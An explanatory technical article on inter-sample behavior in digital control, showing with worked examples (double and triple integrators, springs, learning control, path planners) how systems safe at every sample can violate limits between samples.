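# Inter-sample behavior and the gap between discrete-time and continuous-time safety guarantees

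## What does a digital controller's model leave out?

Inter-sample behavior is what a physical system does between a digital controller's measurements. The controller takes a measurement, computes a command and holds that command until the next measurement, while the system keeps moving. Engineers mostly design and check such controllers on a discrete-time model, which steps from one measurement to the next. The physical system can therefore violate a safety limit between two steps even if the model satisfies it at every step.

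For example, suppose a mass on a straight track must keep its position between −10 and 10 metres and its velocity between −10 and 10 metres per second, and the strongest push available changes its velocity by 10 metres per second every second. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (Schutz, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) studies a system with these limits, and one of the controllers it considers acts every 1.5 seconds. Suppose the controller first measures the mass at 9 metres, moving outward at 8 metres per second. It applies the full push backward for 1.5 seconds, then a forward push a little under half as strong for another 1.5 seconds, then no push.

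| Time (s) | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | yes |
| 0.5 | 11.75 | 3 | no |
| 0.8 | 12.2 | 0 | no |
| 1.0 | 12 | −2 | no |
| 1.5 | 9.75 | −7 | yes |
| 3.0 | 4.5 | 0 | yes |

After three seconds the mass is at rest at 4.5 metres and stays there, so every measurement the controller takes is within the limits. But the mass spends nearly nine-tenths of the time between the first and second measurements out of bounds. It crosses the 10-metre limit 0.14 seconds after the first measurement and comes back inside less than 0.04 seconds before the second.

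### The sampler, the hold and the loop

Nešić and Postoyan, in *Nonlinear Sampled-Data Systems*, define a sampled-data system as one in which a digital computer controls a continuous-time plant (the physical system). A sampler measures the plant's output, such as a temperature or a position, at the instants 0, T, 2T and so on, where T is the sampling period. A control algorithm turns each measurement into a numerical command. A hold device then converts the sequence of commands into a signal that exists at every moment and can drive a motor or a valve. This signal affects the plant's output, which the sampler measures again at the next sampling instant.

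Digital controllers usually use a zero-order hold, which keeps each command constant for one sampling period T: u(t) = u(kT) for kT ≤ t < (k+1)T, where k counts the measurements. It is called zero-order because a constant is a polynomial of degree zero. *Computer Control*, by Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, also describes a first-order hold, which joins successive commands with straight lines to avoid sudden jumps in the signal sent to the machinery. This requires the next command before it exists, so a working version has to rely on a prediction.

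With a zero-order hold, the controller updates its command only once per sampling period. Between updates, the command stays constant regardless of what has happened since the last measurement.

The measurements alone don't determine what happened between samples either. Wittenmark and colleagues plot two sine waves, one of 0.1 and one of 0.9 cycles per second, that agree at every whole second, so a sampler with a period of one second returns the same numbers for both. An engineer also needs the plant's equation of motion to say anything about the time between samples.

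### The exact discretization

For a linear plant that equation is

dx/dt = A x + B u,

where x is the state (for the mass, its position and velocity), u is the command, and A and B are constant matrices. Over one period the hold keeps u at the value u(kT), and this makes the equation easy to solve. Multiply both sides by exp(−At), so that the terms in x combine into the derivative of exp(−At) x(t). Integrate from kT to a moment s seconds later, and multiply back by the matching exponential. The command, being constant, comes out of the integral:

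x(kT + s) = exp(As) x(kT) + [ ∫₀ˢ exp(Ar) dr ] B u(kT), for 0 ≤ s ≤ T.

Here exp(As) is the matrix exponential, the sum I + As + (As)²/2 + (As)³/6 and so on, with I the identity matrix. Setting s = T gives the state at the next sample:

x((k+1)T) = A_d x(kT) + B_d u(kT), with A_d = exp(AT) and B_d = ∫₀ᵀ exp(As) B ds.

This is the exact discretization of the plant, a transition map that takes the present sampled state and the held command and returns the next sampled state. The derivation involves no approximation and requires only that the plant is linear, the command is constant over the period, and the command changes only at the sampling instants.

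The mass on the track is the standard small example. Engineers call it the double integrator, because integrating the force once gives the velocity and integrating again gives the position. Wittenmark and colleagues use it, up to a constant factor, as a model of the arm that positions the head of a disk drive. With position first and velocity second, and u standing for force divided by mass, its matrices are

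```
A = [ 0  1 ]      B = [ 0 ]
    [ 0  0 ]          [ 1 ]
```

Multiplying A by itself gives zero, so the series for the exponential stops after two terms and exp(As) is just I + As. The integral is then elementary, and the exact discretization is

```
A_d = [ 1  T ]      B_d = [ T²/2 ]
      [ 0  1 ]            [  T   ]
```

With T = 1.5, the entry T²/2 equals 1.125. Starting from 9 metres and 8 metres per second with u = −10, the map gives the exact next position, 9 + 1.5 × 8 − 1.125 × 10 = 9.75, and the exact next velocity, 8 − 1.5 × 10 = −7.

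The formula for a general s also covers the rest of the interval. At s = 0.8 it gives 9 + 0.8 × 8 − 0.32 × 10 = 12.2, the peak of the excursion. Discretization sets s equal to T, which discards the information needed to find the violation and leaves only the sampled values, 9 followed by 9.75. Wittenmark and colleagues call this the stroboscopic model, after the lamp that shows a moving machine only in flashes, and caution that it carries no information about what happens between the sampling points. Nešić and Postoyan call this omission the main drawback of discrete-time models.

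### The Euler model

Many discrete-time models are not exact even at the samples. The simplest approximation, the Euler model, takes the rate of change at the start of the period and multiplies it by the length of the period:

x((k+1)T) ≈ x(kT) + T (A x(kT) + B u(kT)).

For the double integrator, the Euler model reproduces A_d correctly, but its B_d contains 0 and T instead of T²/2 and T. As a result, a force changes the velocity during a step, but the position responds only one step later.

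At a period of 1.5 seconds the error is large. From the opening state, the Euler model predicts a position of 21 metres at the next sample, but the mass is actually at 9.75 metres. The error can also go the other way. If the mass starts at rest at 9 metres and is pushed gently outward with u = 2, the Euler model predicts that it will still be at 9 metres after 1.5 seconds, safely inside, when it will actually have reached 11.25 metres.

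Under a constant force u over a total time τ, the Euler model's final position is off by uτT/2, so shortening the step T reduces the error proportionally. With fifteen steps of 0.1 seconds, the model puts the mass in the opening example at 10.5 metres, when its true position is 9.75 metres.

Designers use approximate models because exact ones are often unavailable. Finding the exact model of a nonlinear plant requires solving nonlinear differential equations analytically, which Nešić and Postoyan note is typically impossible. They also warn that a controller can stabilize the approximate model at every sampling period, however short, and still destabilize the exact one.

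An Euler model can give the wrong state at the sample times, and a better formula or a smaller step reduces that error. Exact discretization of a linear plant removes the error, but the model still leaves out the state's path between samples.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Let h be a safety function, a function of the state that is non-negative exactly where the state is safe. For the mass, h(x) can be 10 minus the larger of |position| and |velocity|. A motion x(t) of the plant under held commands has

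- sample-time safety if h(x(kT)) ≥ 0 for every k = 0, 1, 2, …
- all-time safety if h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t ≥ 0.

All-time safety implies sample-time safety, because the sampling instants are among the times t. The converse is false, as the opening example shows. There, h is 1 at the first sample, 0.25 at the second, and 5.5 at every later one, but it falls to −2.2 at 0.8 seconds. That violation happens only once, but a suitable alternating force makes a double integrator violate safety between samples in every period.

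Schulze Darup (2015) notes in *Efficient constraint adaptation for sampled linear systems* that a linear plant can violate a constraint between samples even when its discretized model matches it exactly, and satisfies the constraint, at every sampling instant. He adds that designers often apply the plant's constraints to the discretized system unchanged. They then require safety only at the sampling instants, although the original requirement was safety at all times.

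The confusion can make a slow controller look better than a fast one. Schutz and colleagues compute the largest control invariant set for the mass, which is the set of states from which permitted commands can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. They use exact discretizations with periods of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds and check the limits only at the samples. The slower controller has the larger set, but only because its limits are checked less often. A controller that acts every 0.5 seconds can do anything the slower one can by issuing each command three times in a row.

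The opening state is one of them. At 8 metres per second, stopping under full braking takes 8²/(2 × 10) = 3.2 metres, so a mass at 9 metres will reach at least 12.2 metres whatever the controller does and however often it acts. The state still counts as recoverable in a model with a period of 1.5 seconds, but not in one with a period of 0.5 seconds, because the next sample then lies at 11.75 metres or beyond.

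Violations also occur where a controller could have avoided them. Sopasakis (2026), in *Sampled-data optimal control of linear fractional-order systems*, works with plants whose evolution depends on their whole past, not only their present state. In his example, the first component of the state must not fall below −0.55, and the sampling period is 0.2. He first starts the system on the limit and moving outward. With the limit enforced only at the samples, this component reaches about −0.628 at time 0.065, though no command could have prevented some violation from that start. From his second start, at about −0.459, some commands keep the whole trajectory within the limit. A planner that enforces the limit only at the samples still lets the component reach −0.555, about one per cent beyond the limit.

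Drone planning has the same weakness. Yuan and Yu (2025), in *Sequential Convex Programming with Filtering-Based Warm-Starting...*, observe that many planners for groups of drones enforce collision avoidance only at separate points along each trajectory, so violations can occur between the points. Adding points lowers the risk but takes more computation. In their test problem, the drones may fly at up to 3 metres per second and must keep 1 metre apart. Two drones meeting head-on at full speed close at 6 metres per second, so they go from 1 metre apart on one side to 1 metre apart on the other in a third of a second. Checks spaced more widely than that can miss a direct collision.

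### World models and what "verified" means

A world model is a model, often learned from data, that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. Some work uses the term for a model that does only part of this. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), a trained world model replaces a camera. Given a vehicle's state and a few physical conditions such as the lighting, it renders the image the camera would produce. A neural network controller acts on that image, and a hand-written equation then moves the vehicle forward by one time step. The equation is an Euler step, which adds the rate of change times the step length to the present state.

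This step-by-step form suits verification tools, which take a function and a set of inputs and compute a region certain to contain every output. One step of the loop, from state to image to command to next state, is such a function, so a tool can apply it repeatedly and compare each resulting region with the unsafe states, making only finitely many comparisons for a finite number of steps. A limit that must hold at every moment imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each time t, so Sopasakis has to replace them with a finite set of stricter ones before a computer can solve his problem. There is also some incentive to use long steps, because each region is computed from the previous one and carries over its overestimate, so more steps over the same stretch of time tend to give a looser result and require more computation.

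Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting states of an emergency-braking problem into 10,000 cells. They count a cell as verified if, from every state in it and for every image the world model can render, the modeled car reaches its goal at some step and is not in an unsafe state at any step. With color images, they verify 4,677 cells, find a failing case in 3,498 and leave 1,825 undecided, nearly all of them not yet analyzed. They state that the guarantee holds for the surrogate system, in which the world model replaces the camera, and that no formal result connects this system to the one with the camera.

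The definition also refers only to steps, so it guarantees only that a model is safe at sample times. For the braking car, this limitation probably matters little. The car moves toward the obstacle until it stops, so it is closest at the end of any interval, and because it is always slowing down, an Euler step overstates the distance it covers. In a second problem, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and the model checks its position every 0.05 seconds, so it travels only 25 centimetres between checks. But the definition of "verified" does not require a system to brake steadily or to move only a short distance between checks. The mass on the track, stepped every 1.5 seconds with its exact transition map, also avoids the unsafe states at every step.

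## How can a system be safe at every sample and unsafe in between?

A controller can send the mass on the track out of bounds in every period, indefinitely, while every position it measures is exactly zero.

### A force that alternates with the samples

Write p_k and v_k for the position and velocity at sample k. Suppose the mass is at position zero at one sample, moving at velocity v, and the designer has asked only that its position be zero at the next sample too. The exact discretization gives the next position as vT + uT²/2, so only one command works: u = −2v/T. That command also changes the velocity to v + uT = −v. The mass arrives back at zero with the same speed in the opposite direction, the next command is the same push the other way, and the cycle repeats:

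u_k = −2v_k/T, v_{k+1} = −v_k, p_k = 0 for every k.

The position s seconds into a sampling interval is vs(1 − s/T), which peaks at vT/4 halfway through. With v = 4 metres per second and T = 1 second, the command alternates between −8 and 8 metres per second squared, and the mass swings 1 metre to one side, then 1 metre to the other. If the mass must stay within half a metre of zero, so that h(x) = 0.5 − |position|, then h is 0.5 at every sample and −0.5 in the middle of every interval, and the mass is out of bounds 71 per cent of the time.

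The sampled transfer function, which relates the commands to the sampled positions, shows why this is possible. Eliminating the velocity from the exact discretization leaves

p_{k+2} − 2p_{k+1} + p_k = (T²/2)(u_{k+1} + u_k).

Let z stand for moving one sample ahead. The relation becomes (z − 1)² p = (T²/2)(z + 1) u, so the transfer function from command to position is

(T²/2)(z + 1)/(z − 1)².

A zero of a transfer function is a value of z that makes its numerator zero. If z₀ is a zero and the plant starts in the right state, a command sequence proportional to z₀^k can run forever without appearing in the sampled output. Here z₀ is −1, so the sequence is the alternating force (−1)^k.

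Sampling and holding create this zero; neither the continuous plant nor the Euler model has it. *A Model-Based Extended State Observer for Discrete-Time Linear Multivariable Systems* (2025) shows that, for a second-order plant sampled every 0.01 seconds, exact discretization introduces a zero at −1 and the Euler method does not. For the alternating force, the Euler model puts the mass at 0, 4, 0 and 4 metres at successive samples. It predicts violations at the samples, where there are none, and makes the swing four times too large.

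Ohnishi, Strijbosch and Oomen (2022), in *State-tracking iterative learning control in frequency domain design for improved intersample behavior*, simulate a double integrator with T = 1 following a reference position whose velocity jumps. A controller that inverts the sampled model matches the reference at every sample but oscillates around it in between. A second controller computes its commands two at a time so that position and velocity both match the reference at every second sample. It misses the reference at some of the other samples but follows it more closely between samples.

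The same change stops the alternating motion. Starting from zero at 4 metres per second, the commands −6 and then 2 bring the mass to rest at zero after two seconds. The mass moves further out than before, to 1.33 metres, but only once, and the sample at one second reads 1 metre, so the violation appears in the measurements.

### An oscillation that the samples miss

The alternating motion depends on the controller, since the mass would be 4 metres away at the next sample if the force stopped. Jury (1957), in *Hidden oscillations in sampled-data control systems*, traced another kind of hidden motion to the plant. If the plant oscillates after a brief push, its response also oscillates between samples. When the sampling period is at least half the period of that oscillation, the z-transform, the standard method for calculating with sampled signals, does not show it. Jury recommended the modified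 z-transform, which gives the response at a chosen fraction of the way through each sampling period.

A mass on a spring that swings once per second follows the equation d²p/dt² = −ω²p + u, with ω = 2π. If it swings freely (u = 0) with an amplitude of 1 metre and passes through the centre at a sampling instant, its position is sin(2πt). A sensor that reads the position every 0.5 seconds then returns zero every time, just as it would if the mass were at rest at the centre.

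Varying the command doesn't expose the motion either. A held command u moves the centre of the swing to u/ω². Half a cycle later, the mass is at the mirror image of its starting point about that new centre, and its velocity has reversed:

p_{k+1} = −p_k + 2u_k/ω²

v_{k+1} = −v_k.

The velocity does not appear in the equation for the position, so no sequence of commands can make the readings depend on it, and the controller cannot detect the 1-metre swing. The command does not appear in the equation for the velocity, so the controller cannot stop the swing either. *Mathematical Control Theory* (Sontag, 1998) works through this case for a pendulum, where the held input can put the sampled position anywhere but the sampled velocity only changes sign, whatever the input.

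If the controller holds its command for a full cycle, the force opposes the motion for half the interval and assists it for the other half, as Sontag explains. The system therefore ends the interval with the same position and velocity it started with, whatever the command.

Kalman, Ho and Narendra published the general condition for avoiding this loss in 1963. A plant is controllable if some command signal can take it from any state to any other. Sontag proves that a controllable linear plant remains controllable with a zero-order hold if

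T(λ − μ) ≠ 2πik

for every two eigenvalues λ and μ of the matrix A and every nonzero whole number k, where i is the square root of −1. Each eigenvalue λ corresponds to a natural motion of the plant that evolves as exp(λt), and so changes by a factor exp(λT) from one sample to the next. When the condition fails, two different motions have the same factor, and the sampled model cannot separate them. For a plant with a single command, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. A parallel result covers whether the measurements determine the state.

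Engineers call the periods that violate the condition pathological. The spring has eigenvalues 2πi and −2πi, which differ by 4πi, so its pathological periods are 0.5 seconds, 1 second, 1.5 seconds and so on. Damping shifts the real parts of both eigenvalues equally, so their difference is still imaginary. A lightly damped spring therefore also has pathological periods, though its hidden motion dies away. The double integrator has none, because both its eigenvalues are zero.

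Sontag also gives a simpler, stricter rule, which is to sample at more than twice the plant's highest natural frequency. For the spring, this means a sampling period below 0.5 seconds. A period just below that satisfies the rule but is of little practical use. At 0.49 seconds, the first reading after the start is about 6 centimetres, and the readings take 25 samples, or more than 12 seconds, to reach the full metre, although the mass reaches a distance of 1 metre twice every second.

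Measuring every state variable at each sample doesn't always reveal what happens in between if the equation of motion is unknown. Schaa and Berger (2026), in *Data-Based Analysis of Relative Degree and Zero Dynamics in Linear Systems*, construct two continuous plants with the same sampled model at a period of 0.1 seconds. Without a command, the state of each plant spirals inward in a plane. One turns at 3 radians per second, and the other makes one extra full turn per sampling period. If both start at (1, 0), the first coordinate is 0.86 at the next sample in both. It falls steadily from 1 to 0.86 in the slow plant, but swings to about −0.95 between the samples in the fast one. If the safety limit is that this coordinate must stay above zero, both plants satisfy it at the two samples, but the fast plant violates it in between.

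The two plants also respond differently to control. When a continuously varying command keeps an output chosen by Schaa and Berger at zero, the rest of the state decays at a rate of 25 per second in the slow plant but grows at about 356 per second in the fast one. A world model learned from states recorded 0.1 seconds apart could fit both plants perfectly. Schaa and Berger prove that only one continuous plant can match sampled models at two periods if the ratio of the periods is irrational, because whole-number combinations of the periods then come arbitrarily close to every moment in time. Their results assume data without noise.

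### Commands that grow while the output stays at zero

The alternating force on the double integrator has a constant size. With one more integration between the command and the position, holding the position to zero at every sample in the same way produces commands that grow without limit.

Suppose the command sets how fast the acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed. This makes the plant a triple integrator. Eliminating the velocity and acceleration from its exact discretization gives

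p_{k+3} − 3p_{k+2} + 3p_{k+1} − p_k = (T³/6)(u_{k+2} + 4u_{k+1} + u_k).

If every sampled position is zero, the left side is zero, so the commands must satisfy u_{k+2} = −4u_{k+1} − u_k. Substituting u_k = z^k gives z² + 4z + 1 = 0, whose roots, −2 − √3 ≈ −3.73 and −2 + √3 ≈ −0.27, are the zeros of the sampled transfer function. The part of the command due to the second root fades quickly, but the part due to the first changes sign and grows by a factor of about 3.73 at every step, and the motion between samples grows with it.

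The table shows what happens if the controller acts once per second and the mass starts at position zero with no acceleration and a velocity of only 1 centimetre per second.

| Interval | Position at both ends (m) | Command (m/s³) | Farthest position in between (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.012 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.14 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.26 | −0.165 |
| 5 | 0 | −15.90 | 0.616 |
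| 6 | 0 | 59.34 | −2.298 |

Only one exact ratio of starting acceleration to starting velocity avoids the growing part, and the smallest disturbance or rounding error brings it back.

Many other plants behave in this way. The poles of a continuous transfer function are the roots of its denominator, and the pole excess r is the number of poles minus the number of zeros. For a chain of integrators, r is the number of integrations. Åström, Hagander and Sternby (1984), in *Zeros of Sampled Systems*, derived where the zeros of the sampled model go as the sampling period becomes very short or very long. Wittenmark (1986), in *A Property of the Extra Zeros Due to Sampling*, summarizes the result for short periods. Some of the sampled zeros correspond to zeros the plant already had. The other r − 1 are products of sampling, and as T shrinks they approach the roots of a polynomial that depends only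 on r:

- r = 2: z + 1
- r = 3: z² + 4z + 1
- r = 4: z³ + 11z² + 11z + 1

The plant's other details don't matter because, over a short enough sampling period, it behaves like r integrators in series. For pure integrators, the polynomials are exact at every sampling period.

The coefficients of each polynomial read the same in both directions, so if z is a root, 1/z is too. Weller, Moran and colleagues (2001), in *Sampling zeros and the Euler-Frobenius polynomials*, prove that the roots are real, negative and distinct. With r = 2, the only root must be its own reciprocal, so it is −1. With r = 3 or more, there are at least two roots, and only one of them can be −1. Any other root has a reciprocal partner, and one of the two lies outside the unit circle, meaning its absolute value is greater than 1. Every plant with three or more excess poles therefore acquires such a zero when the sampling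 is fast enough.

Wittenmark warns designers not to cancel these zeros. A controller that inverts the sampled model of the triple integrator has to divide by z + 3.73, which makes the command unstable. The growth isn't always as obvious as in the table. Longman, Liu and Elsharhawy (2023), in *A Method to Speed Up Convergence of Iterative Learning Control*, note that people who refine a repeated motion from one run to the next may stop before they see it.

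### An unasked question or missing information

For the double and triple integrators, the full sampled state and the command contain all the information needed to find the violation. Even a controller that measures only position can work out the velocity of the double integrator from two successive readings and the command between them:

v_k = (p_{k+1} − p_k)/T − u_kT/2.

With two readings of zero and a command of −8, this gives a velocity of 4 metres per second, which produces the 1-metre swing. The safety test misses the violation because it evaluates h only at the samples.

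Software changes can fix this without a new sensor. The controller can evaluate h along the path between samples, include the velocity in the limit, or tighten the position limit by a margin. The designer can also restrict the commands or accept less exact results at the samples. *Ripple Phenomena in Digital Repetitive Control* (1991) studies systems that track periodic signals with no steady error at the samples, and finds that larger ripples between samples come mainly from larger steady-state commands. For plants with a zero outside the unit circle, Longman and colleagues describe methods that avoid the unstable command by not requiring zero error for the first time step or first few steps.

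None of this is enough for the spring read every 0.5 seconds. Its readings are all zero however far the spring swings between them, so no calculation from those readings can bound the amplitude. A margin would help only if the designer knew a limit on the amplitude from another source, such as the spring's initial energy.

Fixing this requires different measurements. One extra reading, a quarter of a second after any of the others, would show the full metre. A velocity sensor would also reveal the swing, even at the old sampling instants, but the controller still couldn't stop it, because a command held for half a cycle cannot change the sampled speed. Using a suitable shorter period for both the sensor and the command restores both detection and control.

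For the double integrator, faster sampling reduces the swing between samples. At speed v, the swing is vT/4. If the command is limited to u_max, the speed in the alternating cycle is at most u_max T/2, so the swing is at most u_max T²/8. With a limit of 10 metres per second squared, this is 1.25 metres at a period of 1 second and 1.25 centimetres at 0.1 seconds. In *A Limiting Property of the Inverse of Sampled-Data Systems*, Sogo and Adachi (2001) prove a related result for plants with one or two more poles than zeros. Over a finite time interval, the sampled inverse's command converges to the continuous inverse's command as the period shrinks, whether or not the sampled zeros are stable.

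For the spring, a higher sampling rate helps only if the new sampling period is not also pathological. Doubling the rate from one reading per second to two replaces one pathological period with another.

For the triple integrator, faster sampling makes the growth worse, because the factor of 3.73 applies to each step and a shorter period fits more steps into each second. With T = 0.1 and the same starting velocity of 1 centimetre per second, the first three commands are −6, 30 and −114 metres per second cubed. If the actuator could deliver the commands, the mass would swing out by about 166 metres in the interval that begins after one second, compared with 12 millimetres for T = 1. A real actuator reaches its limit within a few steps, after which the controller cannot keep even the sampled positions at zero.

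If the plant settles by itself, sampling more slowly can move the zero that lies outside the unit circle to the inside. For three identical lags in series, with the transfer function 1/(s + 1)³ and time in seconds, this happens once the sampling period exceeds about 1.84 seconds. But the plant then runs longer between corrections. To keep the fast sampling, a designer can stop requiring zero error at every sample and instead bring position, velocity and acceleration to their targets together, which takes three commands for the triple integrator.

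## What happens when an optimizer is scored only at the samples?

The force that keeps a mass's motion from showing up in its samples must be exactly the right size at every step, so a designer is unlikely to choose it by accident. But an optimizer can routinely find it if the score counts only the errors at the samples. Motion between samples then doesn't affect the score, so a command that causes a large swing between them can still score perfectly.

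The mass on the track again passes position zero at 4 metres per second. It receives a new command every second, and the task is to keep it at zero. The table compares the alternating force, which moves the mass 1 metre away from zero and back between samples, with the commands that stop the mass after two seconds. It gives two scores for each, the squared distance from zero summed over the samples and the same quantity integrated over time.

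| Commands (m/s²) | Sum over samples (m²) | Integral over 10 s (m²·s) | Integral over 60 s (m²·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8, 8, −8, 8, … | 0 | 5.3 | 32 |
| −6, 2, 0, 0, … | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The sum over the samples favors the oscillation however long it lasts. The integral favors stopping.

### Learning a command over repeated trials

Iterative learning control refines the command for a machine that repeats the same motion, such as an industrial robot, a printer or a chip-making machine. After each trial, an algorithm uses the recorded errors and a model of the machine to compute a better command for the next trial. Because the algorithm runs between trials, it can adjust the command for each moment using errors from the whole trial, including those that occurred after that moment.

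This makes the method powerful but also prone to hidden motion. In *Suppressing Intersample Behavior in Iterative Learning Control*, Oomen, van de Wijdeven and Bosgra (2008) point out that the method can suppress errors at every frequency up to half the sampling frequency, without the trade-off between frequencies that limits feedback control. The alternating force is exactly at half the sampling frequency.

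They distinguish two objectives. Let e(t) be the difference between the position the machine should have and the position it does have, and let w be the sequence of commands. In their simplest form, the objectives are

- sample-only: J_s(w) = Σ e(kT)², summed over the samples of one trial
- continuous-time: J_c(w) = ∫ e(t)² dt, over the whole trial.

Let w_s be the command that minimizes J_s and w_c the command that minimizes J_c. Then

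J_c(w_s) ≥ J_c(w_c),

because no command has a lower J_c than w_c. Oomen and colleagues note that the gap between the two sides depends on the machine and the signals acting on it, and can become arbitrarily large.

For the mass, the alternating force is the sample-only optimum, with J_s = 0, but its J_c grows by 0.53 for every second the task lasts. The best possible J_c is at most 1.33, because the stopping commands achieve that. The gap between the alternating force's J_c and the best possible one therefore grows without limit as the task gets longer. With a triple integrator, the hidden motion grows by a factor of about 3.73 per step and the squared error grows about fourteenfold, so even a short task can produce a huge gap.

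### What the learning algorithm does

Stack the commands of one trial into a vector w and the recorded errors into a vector e. The model supplies a matrix G that relates a change in the commands to a change in the errors:

e_new = e_old − G(w_new − w_old).

Before each trial, the algorithm chooses the w_new that minimizes the predicted squared error plus a penalty on the change in the command. A designer can also penalize the size of the command. A larger penalty on changes slows learning but makes it less sensitive to noise that differs from trial to trial.

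If the algorithm records one error per command, it has as many commands to adjust as errors, so it can usually drive every recorded error to zero. If it records four errors per command, the errors outnumber the commands and it generally can't make them all zero, so it chooses the commands that give the smallest total squared error.

Oomen and colleagues use this difference in their remedy, which they call multirate learning. Minimizing J_c directly would require a continuous record of the error, which a computer cannot take. But many machines can record measurements faster than they can update their commands. The feedback controller must compute each command in real time, which limits how often it can act. The learning algorithm computes between trials, so it can use the extra measurements without producing commands any faster. As the time between measurements shrinks, the multirate objective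 approaches the continuous-time one. With a zero-order hold, two to five measurements per command are typically enough, because holding the command smooths out its fastest variations.

The main simulation uses a double integrator with a mass of 1. A feedback controller stabilizes it and updates its command every 0.01 seconds, while a sensor records the position every 0.0025 seconds, four times per command. Sample-only learning uses every fourth measurement, and multirate learning uses all of them. Neither penalizes the size of the command, and both run for ten trials. The scores below are squared errors, weighted so that the two columns are comparable.

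| | Score at the command instants | Score at all measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| After sample-only learning | 0 | 10.3 |
| After multirate learning | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Sample-only learning achieves a perfect score at the samples. It also reduces the error at the finer measurements, but leaves it roughly thirty times as large as multirate learning does. This larger error cannot be detected from the data that sample-only learning uses. It occurs because the learning algorithm cancels the sampling zero at −1, as a controller that inverts the sampled model does. According to Oomen and colleagues, changing the sampling frequency would not fix this, because the zero stays at −1.

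They also try two simpler remedies. One is to penalize the size of the command, since the hidden oscillation needs a force to sustain it. Even a very small penalty considerably reduces the error between samples and slightly increases the error at the samples, though multirate learning still does better on the fine measurements. The paper calls this an ad hoc solution. The penalty applies to all large commands, whether or not they cause hidden motion, and the designer cannot tell directly from the sampled errors how large the penalty should be.

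The other option is to learn from the velocity error instead of the position error. Only one integration separates the force from the velocity, so sampling creates no extra zero. Oomen and colleagues judge the resulting motion between samples acceptable, but sample-only learning still raises the fine-measurement score from 1.0 to 1.8 while reducing the score at the command instants from 4.0 to 0. Multirate learning brings the fine-measurement score to 0.6 and the command-instant score to 1.5. Removing the sampling zero therefore removes one cause of hidden motion, but the sample-only objective still doesn't measure motion between the samples.

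### When learning makes the machine worse

In a second simulation, sample-only learning increases the machine's overall error. Oomen, van de Wijdeven and Bosgra (2009), in *Low-Order System Identification and Optimal Control of Intersample Behavior in ILC*, model two small masses joined by a spring and a damper. The command changes 500 times per second, and a sensor takes 1,500 measurements per second. After 20 trials of sample-only learning, the error at the command instants is zero, but the error score based on the fine measurements has risen from 624 to 804. Multirate learning lowers that score to 413.

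The initial error contains two main oscillations, at 125 and 437.5 cycles per second. At 500 readings per second, an oscillation at 437.5 cycles per second can give the same readings as one at 500 − 437.5 = 62.5. Sample-only learning removes the 125-cycle oscillation correctly, but it treats the 437.5-cycle oscillation as a slow one at 62.5 cycles per second and adds a real motion at that frequency to cancel it. The two motions cancel at the samples, but the machine now has both of them between samples.

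Multirate learning also removes the 125-cycle oscillation, but not the 437.5-cycle one, because a command that changes only 500 times per second cannot cancel it. The error at the samples therefore stays above zero. A perfect sampled score would indicate a problem in this case, since no available command could have removed the error itself.

Multirate learning also relies on separate measurements, so a fast enough vibration could still go undetected. It minimizes total error, which a brief, large excursion may hardly affect. A lower score means that the machine follows its path more closely overall, but it doesn't prove that h ≥ 0 at every moment.

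### The experiment on a motion stage

Ohnishi and colleagues also built a learning method on their idea of matching the whole state every few samples, and tested it on a real machine. The method does not need faster measurements. It matches the state once every n samples, where n is the order of the model, because a controller generally needs n commands to set n state variables.

The experiment used a rotating stage that repeated an 800-millisecond motion. The controller took a measurement and issued a command every 6 milliseconds. A separate record, taken every 0.5 milliseconds, showed what happened between those measurements, but the learning algorithms did not use it. The model had order three, so the new method set its targets every 18 milliseconds.

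The standard method, which learns from the position error at every sample, produced small errors at the samples and large oscillations between them. The oscillations began where the acceleration of the reference motion changed. They also spread to earlier times, because the inverse of the sampled model is unstable and the algorithm has to start its correction early to keep the command bounded. The new method also had errors between samples where the acceleration changed, but they did not spread.

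With an accurate model, the new method's best trial tracked the motion 12 times better than the standard method's best trial. With a deliberately inaccurate model, both methods needed a filter to ensure that the error shrank from trial to trial, and the advantage fell to a factor of 1.8. A simpler filter design, which suppressed more of the learning, left the new method with larger errors than the standard one.

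The new method gives up some accuracy at the samples. It aims for a small error only at every third sample, and the stage can deviate from its path at the two in between. A higher-order model would lengthen this interval. The standard method might be better for a machine that must be accurate at particular instants, for example because it does its work only then. *Improving intersample behavior in discrete-time system inversion* (van Zundert, Ohnishi and colleagues, 2020) presents an approach that lets the designer choose a balance between error at the samples and error between them, and tests it in simulations and experiments.

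### Planners that cut through obstacles

A discrete-time path planner chooses a vehicle's waypoints, which are its positions at successive time steps, to minimize time, distance or effort. As with the groups of drones, checking for collisions only at the waypoints can miss one that happens between them.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, the planner uses steps of 0.5 seconds, and a round obstacle of radius 2 metres lies in the middle of a 45-metre trip. Consecutive waypoints are 5 metres apart and the obstacle is 4 metres wide, so the planner can place one waypoint 2.5 metres before the obstacle's center and the next 2.5 metres after it. Both waypoints are outside the obstacle, but the vehicle drives through its center between them.

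If the waypoints fell at random along this line, they would all miss the obstacle only one time in five. But a planner that can adjust the vehicle's speed slightly can place them so that they all miss it. The straight line then satisfies every constraint the planner has, and going around the obstacle would add at least 18 centimetres to the trip, so minimizing path length sends the vehicle into the obstacle.

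*Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Control Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* gives an example in which the planner minimizes control effort instead. The vehicle is outside the obstacle at every instant the planner checks, but its path crosses the obstacle between the sixth and seventh instants.

The oldest remedy is to inflate the obstacle. Suppose the vehicle moves in a straight line between waypoints that are at most 5 metres apart, and every waypoint must be at least R metres from the obstacle's center. The path comes closest to the center when the two waypoints lie symmetrically on either side, each at distance R. The midpoint of the path is then √(R² − 2.5²) metres from the center. For this to be at least 2 metres, R must be at least

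√(2² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.2 metres.

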